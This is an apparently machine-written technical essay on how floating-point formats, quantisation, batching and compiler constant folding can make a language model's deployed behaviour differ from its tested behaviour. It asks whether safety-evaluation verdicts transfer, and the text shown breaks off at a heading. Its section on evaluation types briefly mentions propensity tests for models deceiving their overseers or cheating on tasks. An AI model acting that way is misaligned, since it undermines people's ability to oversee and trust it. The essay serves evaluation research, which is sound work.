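# Floating-point differences between evaluation and deployment hardware, and whether safety evaluations survive them

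## Floating-point arithmetic, quantisation and what it means for an evaluation to transfer

A floating-point number approximates a real number using a fixed number of binary digits, so a computer has to round most results. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists of billions of such numbers, called weights, and produces each word of an answer by multiplying and adding them. The rounded results differ slightly when the same weights run in different number formats, on different chips or under different programs. Usually nobody would notice, but occasionally the difference changes a word, and everything after that word may change too.

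Floating-point differences matter for safety evaluations, which test, for instance, whether a model refuses harmful requests, because developers and outside bodies often test a different configuration from the one users reach. A developer may test in a 16-bit format on its own servers while a hosting company serves an 8-bit version and hobbyists run a 4-bit one on laptops. Compilers have an older form of this problem. In constant folding, a compiler calculates a fixed expression in advance on its own machine, which can put a value into the program that the destination machine would never have produced. Here, *numerics* means everything that fixes the rounded result of a computation: number format, order of operations, chip and software routines. An evaluation result *transfers* if it is true under one set of numerics and remains true under another.

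### Number formats and rounding

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, an exponent and a fraction. Its value is the sign, times 1.fraction, times 2 to the power of the exponent. The number −192, an example from a white paper by the chip maker NVIDIA, is −1 × 1.5 × 2⁷, so it has a negative sign, an exponent of 7 and a fraction of .5. The 1 before the point is always there, so it isn't stored.

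More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give a smaller rounding step, the distance from one representable number to the next. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, compare the two common 16-bit formats on both counts, and Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, store the number 1.00012 in each of three formats:

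| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Next number above 1 | 1.00012 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 | 1.00012004 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 6.6 × 10⁴ | 1.000977 | 1 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.007812 | 1 |

FP16 rounds 1.00012 to 1, because the next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.000977. BF16 does the same, and because its representable numbers are further apart, it also rounds 1.003 to 1, while FP16 stores 1.003 as about 1.0029. In both formats, the gap between adjacent representable numbers doubles at each power of two, so the rounding error stays roughly proportional to the number.

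BF16 is less precise than FP16 but has the same range as FP32. In FP16, small values underflow to zero during training unless the program scales them up and later scales them back down. BF16 avoids this problem, and Qi and colleagues say this is why it became the standard format for training. Even smaller formats are used for serving. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) tested weights in an FP8 variant with 3 fraction bits, where the next number above 1 is 1.125.

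Two laboratories could both write "FP32" in their reports and mean different arithmetic. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), a page in the manual of a widely used neural-network library, describes a mode called TF32, in which recent NVIDIA chips take FP32 inputs but use only the first 10 fraction bits. By default, the library turns this mode off for matrix multiplication and on for convolutions (an operation common in image models). In TF32, AMD's MI300 chips round running sums down, while NVIDIA's chips round them to the nearest number.

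### Why the order of a sum matters

The computer rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Yuan and colleagues add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two orders. From left to right in BF16, the first two numbers cancel exactly, and the total is the BF16 number nearest to 0.2, which is 0.2001953. In the other order, 0.1 and 0.2 are added first. Their stored values, 0.1000977 and 0.2001953, sum to 0.3002930, which rounds to 0.3007813 because BF16 numbers in that region are about 0.00195 apart. Subtracting 0.1000977 leaves 0.2006836, which is exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers, and the usual rule for ties picks the upper one here, 0.2011719. The two totals differ by one rounding step, or about half a per cent. FP32 also gives two different totals, but they differ in the eighth decimal place.

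Their other example adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 to a running total of 1. Each number is less than half the gap between 1 and the next BF16 number, so adding them one at a time leaves the total at 1. Adding them together first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

A language model computes sums of thousands of products in every layer. A graphics chip (GPU) splits each sum into pieces, computes many of them at once, and then combines the results. NVIDIA gives the example of two programs that sum four products. One adds them one after another, and the other adds them in pairs and then adds the two results. Both programs follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, and each gives the same answer on every chip that conforms to it, but the two programs' answers can differ. So two chips may give different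 results even though both add correctly, because their software divides the work differently.

A fused multiply-add computes x × y + z as one instruction and rounds only the final result, while a separate multiplication and addition round twice. If x = 1.0008 and each rounding keeps five significant digits, x² − 1 is 0.0016006 with the fused instruction and 0.0016000 with separate operations.

According to its manual, PyTorch therefore does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results across releases, across platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU given the same inputs. It does not even guarantee that a matrix product computed alone will be bit-for-bit identical to the same product computed as part of a batch.

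### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's numbers in fewer bits than training used, commonly 8 or 4, so that the model needs less memory and often runs faster. In its simplest form it is rounding to an evenly spaced grid. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, give the standard symmetric recipe for a set of weights w and a width of N bits:

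$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}-1}, \qquad w_q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot w_q$$

Here s is the scale factor (the spacing of the grid), w_q is the whole number stored in the file, and ŵ is the weight the model uses.

Suppose the largest weight in the set is 0.889 and another is 0.3. At 8 bits the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, so s = 0.889 / 127 = 0.007. Then 0.3 / 0.007 is 42.86, which rounds to 43, and the model uses 43 × 0.007 = 0.301. At 4 bits the whole numbers run only from −7 to 7, so s = 0.127. Then 0.3 / 0.127 is 2.36, which rounds to 2, and the model uses 0.254. The error has grown from 0.001 to 0.046. Any weight between −0.0635 and 0.0635 becomes zero.

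One unusually large weight stretches the grid for all the others, so practical methods divide the weights into small groups and give each group its own scale. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) describes the scheme in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. The standard versions keep one scale for every 32 weights, and a newer family uses blocks of 256 with smaller groups inside them. Two other popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, choose the quantised values to limit the loss in model performance. AWQ, for example, sets its scales based on the typical size of the inputs to each part of a weight matrix.

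The label "4-bit" can therefore refer to several different versions of a model, and a safety result for one version strictly applies only to that version. Marie and Fujita, for example, made four 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each by a different method. The original scored 45.5 on Zulu translation, and the 4-bit versions scored from 42.6 to 45.1.

It also matters which numbers a method quantises. The weights are fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes from the weights and the user's text. The KV cache stores some of these results for earlier parts of the text, so the program need not recompute them for each new word. Shi and Ding (2025), in *Systematic Characterization of LLM Quantization*, label the combinations by bit width: W4A16 has 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, W8A8 has 8 bits for both, and W4A8KV4 has 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations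 and a 4-bit KV cache.

For a tester these are different situations. Quantised weights are a file, which anyone can load and test, and the rounding of the weights is the same for every request. Activations and cache entries come into being while the model runs, so their rounding errors depend on the text. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) notes that errors in a quantised cache may accumulate over a long answer, since every later step reuses the stored values. An evaluation made up of short questions would presumably miss much of that. Nor is a compressed cache always just a matter of storage. According to vLLM's *quantized kvcache*, a manual page for a widely used inference program, an FP8 cache combined with one particular attention routine makes the attention calculation itself run in FP8 too. (Attention is the part of a model that relates each word to the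 earlier ones.)

### The path of a request

An inference program takes in a user's text, runs the model and returns the answer. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how one such program, vLLM, handles requests, based on its code in August 2025. Other inference programs work in broadly similar ways.

Before any arithmetic on the weights starts, the program puts the user's text into a prompt template, which marks which parts come from the user and which from the model. The template often includes a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The program then splits the full text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. These steps involve no rounding, but a different template or a missing system prompt can change what the model does even if the floating-point arithmetic stays the same.

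The scheduler then places the request in a batch, the set of requests that the chip processes together. vLLM can change the batch after every step, so its size varies with traffic. Batching is the first step that can affect the numerics, and users can neither see nor control it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that kernels, the routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication and attention, split their sums into different blocks for different batch sizes. Other people's requests can therefore change the rounding in one's own.

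Nearly all the rounding happens in the forward pass, the run through the model's layers. The formats of the weights, activations and cache affect the rounding, as do the kernels, the chip, and the number of chips the operator splits the model across. The forward pass ends with a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Finally, the program chooses a token. Greedy decoding, also known as temperature zero, takes the one with the highest logit. Otherwise the program draws at random, using a temperature that sets how strongly it favours tokens with higher logits, a seed for the random numbers, and sometimes a cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens. All of these are settings rather than part of the floating-point arithmetic. The program appends the token and repeats the process until it meets a stopping condition, such as a length limit. Each pass builds on the tokens already chosen,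 so one changed token can lead to a different answer.

A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero. That setting removes random sampling but not rounding differences, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a small shift in the logits can change which one the model picks. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents an option that makes the output independent of the batch. The option is in beta and may slow the program down, and operators have to turn it on separately from setting the temperature and seed.

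Moving a model from a laboratory's server to a hosting company usually changes numerics and settings at once. If the share of harmful requests that the model declines then falls from 95 to 90 per cent, the cause may be the new 4-bit weights or a template that lost the system prompt, and only a test that holds one of them fixed can separate the two. Wu and Xu apply the same method within the numerics, splitting the shift in the logits into four parts by changing one thing at a time: the implementation of an operation, the number format, the inference program and the batch. They add that the size of each part depends on the order of the changes.

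### What safety evaluations measure

Refusal tests measure how many harmful requests a model declines. Many also measure how many harmless requests it declines by mistake. Bias tests check whether a model treats groups of people differently, for example by asking the same question about two applicants who differ only in name.

Dangerous capability tests measure what a model could do for a malicious user, such as finding a way into a computer network or planning the production of a pathogen. Testers try to draw out the model's best performance because they use the result to estimate the upper limit of what it can do. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving the people overseeing it or cheating on a task when cheating is easier. The behaviour may appear in one run out of hundreds, so the counts are small and the estimates rough.

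Some of these results are averages over many inputs, some are estimates of a maximum, and some are counts of rare events. A change in numerics could invalidate one kind but not another.

### Three strengths of transfer

K denotes the numerics used in testing, and K′ the numerics used in deployment. The notation follows Wu and Xu, who treat a model's behaviour as a function of both its weights and the program that executes it.

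*Same-output transfer* holds if the model produces identical text under K and K′ for every test input, with the same settings. This is easy to check, but it easily fails. Wu and Xu ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in BF16 on 500 prompts, once with each prompt alone and once in batches of 50. The greedy choice of token changed on 1.0% of the prompts, even though the weights, chip and format were the same.

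*Same-rate transfer* holds if the behaviour is equally frequent under K and K′, within a tolerance the tester fixes beforehand, even if individual answers differ. Qi and colleagues tested a small reasoning model on competition mathematics questions in three formats. On one set, it scored 62.4% in BF16, 63.1% in FP16 and 62.4% in FP32. Any of the three would have been adequate for measuring only the model's accuracy on such questions.

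*Worst-case transfer* holds if no input that was safe under K fails under K′. Equal refusal rates do not imply it. For example, if a model complies with 20 of 1,000 harmful requests under K and 20 under K′, but only 12 of those requests are the same, the refusal rate is 98% in both cases even though 8 requests that were safe under K fail under K′.

A decision to release a model rarely requires identical text. Identical text is useful for replaying an incident or tracing a bug, but nobody releases a model because it words a refusal in a particular way. Worst-case transfer would be desirable for the gravest harms, where a single success could be enough. But testing rarely establishes the worst case even under K, so there is usually no worst-case guarantee to carry over to K′. For example, a model that passes 1,000 randomly drawn trials without a failure could still, at the usual 95% confidence,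 fail in about 3 of every 1,000 similar requests, or about 3,000 in a million.

That leaves same-rate transfer as the usual requirement, with two qualifications. First, the direction of the change matters. If a model is less able to plan an attack in 4 bits than in 16, the evaluation has failed to transfer, but this does not undermine the release decision. If the model refuses less often in 4 bits, the decision may well be wrong. The dangerous rate must not rise past the limit on which the decision was based.

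The other concerns which inputs the rate is measured on. Marie and Fujita found that one 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.3 points when translating from French into English and 9.7 points when translating from Malayalam. An average dominated by French would have shown almost no loss. A refusal rate measured mostly on English prompts could similarly hide a loss, so the rates have to hold separately for each language and kind of harm that the decision depends on.

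## How a compiler's constant folding can change a program on another machine

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. If the source contains 24 × 60 × 60, the compiler multiplies the numbers itself and puts 86,400 into the finished program. This is called constant folding, and it is harmless with whole numbers. With floating-point numbers, the compiler also has to round, and it may round differently from the machine that will run the program.

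### How folding works

The compiler breaks the source into simple operations and searches for one whose operands are all known at compile time. It computes the result and replaces the operation with that number. The number may be the last missing operand of another operation, so the compiler repeats the search until there is nothing left to fold.

Suppose a function multiplies its input by 60, and the program calls it with 4.2. The compiler may inline the function, which means copying its body to the place where it is called. Both factors are then constants, so the compiler folds the product. If the next line compares the product with 252, the compiler folds the comparison too and deletes the branch that can no longer run. A rounding error during folding can therefore occasionally remove code as well as change a number.

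The machine that runs the compiler is the host, and the machine that will run the program is the target. Often they are the same. A cross-compiler produces programs for a different kind of machine, as when a developer builds a phone app on a laptop. Compilers for GPU programs nearly always run on a CPU.

LLVM is a collection of compiler parts shared by Clang (a C and C++ compiler) and many other compilers. When LLVM folds a call to a function such as tanh, it calls tanh in the maths library of the machine running the compiler. It then keeps the answer unless the call raised an error, according to the notes to the patch *[Analysis] Ensure use of strict fp exceptions in ConstantFolding*. Neither step takes into account the machine that the program will run on.

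### Where host and target can disagree

The IEEE 754 standard allows only one correct result for each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, given the number format and rounding rule. A host that uses the target's format and rounding rule will therefore get the same result as the target.

Some compilers deliberately use a wider format than the program specifies. The D programming language takes advantage of older Intel 80-bit arithmetic, which current x86 chips still support. According to the D manual page *Floating-Point*, D compilers fold constants in at least the widest available format, whatever type the programmer chose. In the manual's example, a program declares 0.2 as a 32-bit constant, subtracts 0.2 and prints 0, because the compiler never rounded the constant to 32 bits. If the program stores 0.2 in a 32-bit variable instead, it prints 2.98 × 10⁻⁹, the rounding error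 of 0.2 in FP32.

The compiler and the processor can also round differently. A program can tell the processor to round every result up, for example, but D compilers always round to the nearest number when they fold constants. Chatelet (2017), in *Floating point constant folding*, set the processor to round up and added a tiny number to 1. The program printed 1 when the compiler folded the sum, and 1.00000011920928955078125, the next FP32 number above 1, when the processor computed it at run time.

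Functions such as sine, exponential and tanh cause more trouble, because in practice no rule fixes their last digit. IEEE 754 requires correct rounding, meaning the representable number nearest to the true answer, but the C language doesn't. Cranmer (2024), in *Floating Point in LLVM*, notes that few libraries round correctly and that most differ from one another on the same input. Kaylor (2019), in *[FP] Constant folding math library functions*, gave the example of a short C program that prints the tanh of a number near 0.96. Clang's optimised version still called tanh when it ran, but it ignored the answer and printed a number that the compiler had already obtained from its own library. If the user links the program to another version of the library, the printed number may differ from the one tanh returns, even on the same machine.

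LLVM folds 32-bit functions by computing the host's 64-bit version and rounding the result. According to a comment in the source code, this always gives the same answer as the 32-bit function. That would be false for a library whose 32-bit functions sometimes miss the nearest 32-bit number, so folding could change a result even when both machines use the same library.

Fused operations are the remaining source of disagreement. Clang often turns x × y + z into an LLVM operation that should be fused if that is faster on the target. Kaylor, in *[FP] Constant folding of floating-point operations*, pointed out that LLVM always folds this operation as fused, even for a target that has no fused instruction. The compiler then rounds once where the target would have rounded twice. Under a more permissive compiler setting, LLVM instead folds with two roundings where the target would fuse.

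### One case worked by hand

Gehr (2023), in *Constant folding differs between Windows and linux builds*, reported a discrepancy in DMD, the reference compiler for D. The program multiplies 4.2 by 60 and drops everything after the decimal point. When DMD folds the product, the answer is 251 on Linux but not on Windows. When 4.2 is in a variable and the processor multiplies at run time, the answer is 252 on both.

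Neither the 80-bit nor the 64-bit format can store 4.2 exactly, because 0.2 in binary is the endless pattern 0.00110011…, and the two formats cut it off at different places. The 80-bit format keeps 61 binary digits after the point and drops a part worth 0.4 of a step, where a step is the gap between neighboring values in that format near 4.2. That is less than half a step, so 4.2 rounds down. The 64-bit format keeps 50 digits and drops 0.8 of its own, larger step, so 4.2 rounds up, to a value 0.2 of a step too high.

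Multiplying by 60 also multiplies the error by 60. The rounding step doubles at 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, so the step near 252 is 32*s*.

| | 80-bit arithmetic | 64-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value of 4.2 | 4.2 − 0.4*s* | 4.2 + 0.2*s* |
| Exact product with 60 | 252 − 24*s* | 252 + 12*s* |
| Distance from 252 in rounding steps | 0.75 below | 0.375 above |
| Nearest representable number | one step below 252 | 252 |
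| After dropping the fraction | 251 | 252 |

In the 80-bit format, the next number below 252 is smaller by only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, but dropping its fraction gives 251. The wider format stores 4.2 more accurately and still gives the worse answer because its small error happens to be downward.

Gehr (2022) had described the problem a year earlier in *The Usual Arithmetic Confusions*, after encountering it in a real program. Gehr attributes it to double rounding, which means rounding first to 80 bits and then again to 64. Double rounding isn't needed to explain the result above, since the exact product of 60 and the stored 4.2 is already below 252. Gehr's program would have worked with 251 everywhere or with 252 everywhere, but it got 251 in some places and 252 in others, which caused a bug that Gehr found hard to track down. The bug report still had the status "new" in December 2024, when the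 project moved it to another bug tracker.

### Compiling for a different machine

A user of NVIDIA's GPU compiler, nvcc, reported a similar jump in *Inconsistent rounding results in __double2int_rn (and related intrinsics)*. The function rounds a 64-bit number to the nearest whole number and sends ties to the even neighbour, so exactly 0.5 becomes 0 and anything slightly above 0.5 becomes 1. Given the smallest 64-bit number above 0.5, the GPU correctly returned 1 when it read the number from memory, but nvcc folded the call to 0 when the number was a constant in the source code.

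NVIDIA confirmed the bug and promised a fix. Its workaround was to switch off optimisation in a late stage of compilation, which suggests that the error arose there, although the user suspected that the compiler lost the last digits while reading the constant. In either case it was a mistake, because the correct answer was clear, whereas two tanh libraries can disagree without either being faulty.

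Larin (2013), in *ConstantFoldBinaryFP and cross compilation*, describes using LLVM on an x86 computer to compile for Hexagon, a Qualcomm processor. Computing the square root of 1.000001 on Hexagon gives about 1 and sets a flag to show that the processor rounded the result. The x86 host failed to report the flag, so LLVM produced wrong code. Larin later traced this to a bug in the host's flag-testing function and asked why a fault in the host should affect a program for Hexagon.

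Free Pascal has the opposite problem from D, because the host has too few digits. Barth (2019), in *Cross-compile for Linux strange behaviour with floating point constants*, explained that 64-bit Windows is essentially the only x86 platform where Free Pascal doesn't support the 80-bit format. A compiler running there can't produce the 80-bit constants that a Linux program needs. Barth advised the user to compile on Linux, or to use 64-bit numbers throughout and explicitly convert every constant to 64 bits. Without the conversion, the compiler tries to use 80 bits for a constant even if all the variables have 64.

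### Emulating the target

GCC, the GNU project's compiler, emulates the target machine's floating-point arithmetic in software instead of using the host's hardware. GCC's manual page *Cross Compilation and Floating Point* explains that a cross-compiler cannot safely use the host's arithmetic. For consistency, GCC uses emulation even when the host and target have the same floating-point format. For maths functions it uses MPFR, a library that computes to any precision and rounds correctly.

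Somebody has to write and maintain the emulation. Free Pascal's developers planned to add it for the 80-bit format, which Barth warned was "not a trivial endeavour". Emulation also doesn't guarantee the same result as the target. It reproduces the target's number format and basic arithmetic, but not its maths library, which can give different last digits. For example, MPFR's correctly rounded tanh will differ from the target's tanh wherever the target's doesn't return the nearest representable number. *Floating-Point Excess Precision* (Kretz, 2024) shows that GCC can also use excess precision when it evaluates expressions at compile time, which means it keeps more digits in intermediate results than the types in the source call for, as happened with the 251 in D.

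A compiler can exactly match the target's result if it has the code of the target's own function. LLVM has this code for AMD's GPUs. According to a participant in *[FP] Constant folding of floating-point operations*, LLVM links in the full body of every maths function, so folding a call mostly means evaluating the same basic operations the GPU would run. Few other targets supply their libraries in that form.

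### Declining to fold, and the dispute in LLVM

A compiler can also leave the call in the program and let the target machine compute it. Kaylor wanted LLVM to do this unless the result is exact or the programmer has set an option that allows inexact results to be folded. Kaylor said that Microsoft's compiler seems to follow this rule, and that Intel's older compiler did too, for the same reasons Kaylor was giving.

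Kaylor is concerned with consistency more than accuracy. People who depend on numerical programs put them through a long validation once, then test each new version, compiler or set of options by comparing its output with that of a build they already trust. If the two differ too much, they have to repeat the whole validation, even if the new numbers are more accurate, because proving that is impractical. Constant folding makes such differences hard to predict. Whether LLVM folds a call can depend on whether it inlined some function, so changing the optimisation settings can change a printed result.

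Matt Arsenault, another LLVM developer, replied that LLVM, C and C++ barely define any requirements for floating-point results, let alone for the values of particular functions. The chapter *Expressions* in the C++ draft standard, for example, recommends consistent results but leaves unspecified whether an expression has the same value at compile time and at run time. It illustrates this with an array of size 1 + int(1 + 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1), where int drops the fraction. In 64-bit arithmetic, the sum in brackets is just under 1, so the array has one element. If the machine keeps 80-bit intermediate results, the same stored constants sum to exactly 1 and the array has two elements.

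When Kaylor first raised the matter in 2019, Hal Finkel made a different objection, replying in *[FP] Constant folding math library functions* that the folded answers differ but are probably no less accurate. Others argued that a compiler can't give that guarantee, because a program may load its maths library only when it starts, so the compiler would have to match libraries that don't exist yet, including their bugs.

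Leaving calls unfolded can also slow a program down. In reply to Larin's question in 2013, Owen Anderson said his customers didn't care about the last digit but became very angry if LLVM failed to fold their function calls. Dan Gohman suggested that the program could reduce the slowdown by computing such values on the target once, outside any loop or even at start-up.

The objection about standards is correct, but it shows only that LLVM violates no guarantee. The user still has to repeat the validation. Finkel's point about accuracy doesn't address the complaint either. In Gehr's bug, both answers were acceptable, but mixing them was not. The point about future libraries does limit what Kaylor can have. Leaving the call in place means that one run of a program uses the same library throughout, but it can't guarantee the same digits on a machine with a different library.

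LLVM still folds constants by default. Kaylor (2025), in *[ConstantFolding] Add support for llvm.atan in constant folding*, restated the problem and added, "I seem to be in the minority in caring about this". A few days earlier, LLVM had gained an option, off by default, to stop folding floating-point function calls. Crawford (2025), in *[ConstantFolding] Add flag to disable call folding*, lists the cases it is for: GPU programs folded on a CPU, cross-compilation, and differing versions of a maths library.

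The option stops LLVM from folding even absolute values, which every machine computes exactly. Arsenault (2025) called that silly in the review of the patch and would have blocked only calls that go through the host's library. Crawford preferred a rule that users can understand without reading LLVM's source, and saw the option mainly as a debugging tool. A developer can compile the program with and without it and compare the results. After finding a constant that changes the results, the developer can load that value from memory, where the compiler can't fold it, and leave folding on for everything else.

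### Correctly rounded functions on both sides

Two libraries that both return the representable number nearest to the true answer will return the same number on any chip. LLVM's developers have wanted such functions for constant folding for years. A contributor to *Constant Fold Logf128 calls* (2024) noted that MPFR could not be used because of its licence. The natural alternative was LLVM libc, the project's own C library, which aims to round every maths function correctly.

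The 2025 proposal *[RFC] Make clang builtin math functions constexpr with LLVM libc* would add maths functions from LLVM libc to APFloat, the software component LLVM already uses for basic arithmetic. Clang would use these functions for expressions that C++ requires it to evaluate at compile time, and the proposal lists the optimiser's folding code as a possible later step. One reviewer worried that somebody might build LLVM itself with "fast maths" options, which allow a compiler to rearrange arithmetic, and so corrupt the functions without noticing. The proposer agreed that the results couldn't be relied on in that case and favoured tests and warnings. The reviewer also pointed out that the C type "long double" can mean any of four formats on common platforms, so the new functions can't rely on the host's version.

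Work has started with the exponential function. In May 2026, the Google engineer Tue Ly (lntue) added correctly rounded 32-bit and 64-bit versions to LLVM (lntue (2026), in *Reland "[APFloat] Add exp functions for single and double"*). LLVM had withdrawn an earlier attempt, and the new one included fixes for older versions of GCC. For now the functions support only rounding to nearest. A patch to let Clang use them at compile time was still being revised in July (Baeder (2026), in *[clang] Make __builtin_exp and __builtin_expf constexpr*).

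LLVM's own maths library is still unfinished, with 35 of 50 higher maths functions complete in 32 bits and 23 of 51 in 64 bits (Ly, *LLVM libc math library 2026++*). LLVM 24, now in development, still folds exponentials, logarithms, sines and tanh by calling the host's library.

Replacing the host's library would make LLVM's output independent of the machine it runs on. In the 2013 discussion, Nick Lewycky and Chandler Carruth asked for this, and Carruth argued that the host's floating-point behaviour should never affect the optimiser's output. Kaylor's problem would remain, because a correctly rounded constant matches the target's result only if the target's library also rounds correctly, and users may not want such a library if it is slower. A participant in the thread about Kaylor's proposal observed that many of the difficulties disappear if a language requires correctly rounded functions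 at both compile time and run time, but C and C++ do not require this.

### Folding in model compilers

The tools that prepare neural networks for deployment fold constants too. They treat a trained model as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and optimise it for a particular device. ONNX Runtime, NVIDIA's TensorRT and Google's XLA find the parts of the graph whose inputs are fixed, compute them once and store the results. ONNX Runtime and XLA normally compute these parts on the CPU, even if the model will run on another chip.

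Folding affects only a small part of a language model's arithmetic, because nearly every operation depends on the user's text, which the compiler doesn't have. The values it could fold include fixed scale factors and tables. For example, many language models mark each token's position with sines and cosines of fixed angles, and a compiler may be able to compute that table in advance. An error in the table would be small, but it would be present in every request.

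A CPU and a GPU may well give different answers for some functions, including sine and cosine. Crawford wanted LLVM to fold a group of NVIDIA GPU functions and listed those whose folded values might differ slightly from the GPU's: approximate sine, cosine, base-2 exponential and logarithm, reciprocals, square roots and reciprocal square roots. A test for the new option compiles the sine of 0.5 for an NVIDIA chip. The compiled program contains the constant 0.4794255 by default, but when the option is on, it contains a call for the GPU to execute.

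Friedman (2025), in the same review, questioned why anyone would fold an approximate GPU function using an inaccurate imitation of it. The hardware presumably uses a specific algorithm, such as a small table with interpolation, which the compiler could reproduce unless the algorithm varies between chips. Some AMD chips do vary. LLVM does not fold AMD's sine and cosine instructions for inputs outside the range −256 to 256, because two generations of AMD chips treat those inputs differently.

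These records document the mechanism for GPU programs in general. None of them reports a case where a folded constant changed a language model's answers, and in large models the differences in summation order described earlier affect far more of the arithmetic.

### From a folded constant to a safety verdict

A safety verdict is a value that testers compute on the host and build into a decision about the target. In the notation introduced earlier, a compiler works out the value of an expression *e* under the host's numerics K and puts it into a program that will run under K′. The program does what its source would have done on the target if

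$$v_K(e) = v_{K'}(e)$$

A tester measures how often a model does something dangerous under K, finds the rate below a limit *L*, and reports that the model passed. The people deciding whether to release it rely on that report, but the model will run under K′, where the true rate must also stay within *L*.

In both cases, nobody recomputes the value on the target unless they choose to. The compiler remedies also have counterparts in safety evaluation. Testers can reproduce the deployed numerics in the laboratory, or test the deployed system instead of carrying a verdict over. Alternatively, the operator can make inference bit-exact so that the laboratory and deployed systems compute the same results. Kaylor's users, who check each new build against one they trust, already work much as a careful evaluator would.

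The analogy between constant folding and safety evaluation is limited. A wrong constant becomes part of the program and changes what it does, but a wrong safety verdict leaves the model unchanged and causes harm through the people who rely on it.

The other difference is that a folded constant is one fixed number, while a verdict is a statistical estimate. Running the expression once on the target shows whether the constant matches, and a difference in the last digit counts as a mismatch. One run on the target can't confirm a verdict, and a small difference doesn't justify withdrawing it. If a model complies with 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, the estimated rate is 2%, give or take about 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the verdict would still stand if the model complied with 23 on the target.

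## What theory says about when rounding changes a model's behaviour

A model writes one token at a time, so rounding can change an answer only by changing a token. Under greedy decoding, a simple condition rules that out. Let z₁ be the highest logit and z₂ the second highest, and suppose that moving from the tested numerics K to the deployed numerics K′ shifts no logit by more than ε. In the worst case z₁ falls by ε and z₂ rises by ε, which narrows the gap by 2ε. The model therefore picks the same token under K′ if

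$$z_1 - z_2 > 2\varepsilon$$

Softmax, the formula that converts logits into probabilities, makes each token's probability proportional to e^z, where z is the token's logit. A gap of g between the top two logits therefore makes the top token e^g times as likely as the runner-up.

### A token that flipped

Yuan and colleagues give an example from two BF16 runs of the same model on the same question, at the token where the answers diverge. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% compared with 46.64% for "know".

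The probabilities in the first run differ by a factor of 1.133, which is e^0.125. BF16 has 7 fraction bits, so between 16 and 32 its numbers are 16/128 = 0.125 apart. If the logits lay in that range, "know" was one rounding step ahead in the first run and lost that lead in the second.

The whole difference at this token looks like one logit moving by one step. Lowering the logit of "know" by 0.125 and leaving the others unchanged would give 46.63% for "know" and 46.64% for "have". It would also raise the third candidate, "need", from 3.18% to 3.38%, close to the 3.39% it had in the second run.

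With ε = 0.125, the condition requires a gap of more than 0.25, so the top token must be at least 1.28 times as likely as the next. "Know" was only 1.13 times as likely, so the condition did not rule out a change in the top token. FP16 numbers in the same range are 1/64 apart, so a one-step error could overturn only a lead of 3% or less. In FP32 almost any lead would be safe. But one step is the smallest amount a stored logit can move, and errors from earlier layers may add up to several steps, so a tester has to measure ε rather than infer it from the number format.

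In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts for four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, running in BF16 on three NVIDIA chips and one from Huawei. They ran each of ten test questions 50 times, each time in a batch with other randomly chosen questions, and compared the token probabilities up to the point where the answers diverged. The logits varied by about the same amount whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9.

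Under softmax, a small shift δ in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. For δ = 0.125, that is 3.1 percentage points when p is 50% and 0.12 points when p is 99%. A model that gives the first word of a refusal a 99% probability will therefore almost always start the same way, and rounding matters for prompts where the probability was already split between tokens.

### How one token changes the rest

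Once rounding flips a token, the two runs are continuing different texts, and this difference matters more than any further rounding. A model would continue "I know" differently from "I have" even in exact arithmetic. The runs may still reach the same conclusion, but nothing in the arithmetic makes them do so.

Rounding is more likely to change a long answer than a short one. If rounding changes each token with probability q, independently of the others, an answer of n tokens stays the same with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over Wikipedia text, once in batches of eight and once with a batch size of one. The most likely token differed at 2.00% of positions in BF16, 0.29% in FP16, and none of the 2,048 positions in FP32. If q took these values, a 500-token answer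 would have a 23% chance of staying the same in FP16 and about a 1 in 25,000 chance in BF16.

The BF16 estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a model usually assigns a higher probability to its own next word than to Wikipedia's. But its general conclusion is right. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model with greedy decoding on a set of mathematics problems, under 12 combinations of chip, number of chips and batch size. The answers diverged somewhere on over 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

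Same-output transfer is therefore a lost cause for long BF16 answers unless the operator fixes the order of operations.

### From tokens to rates

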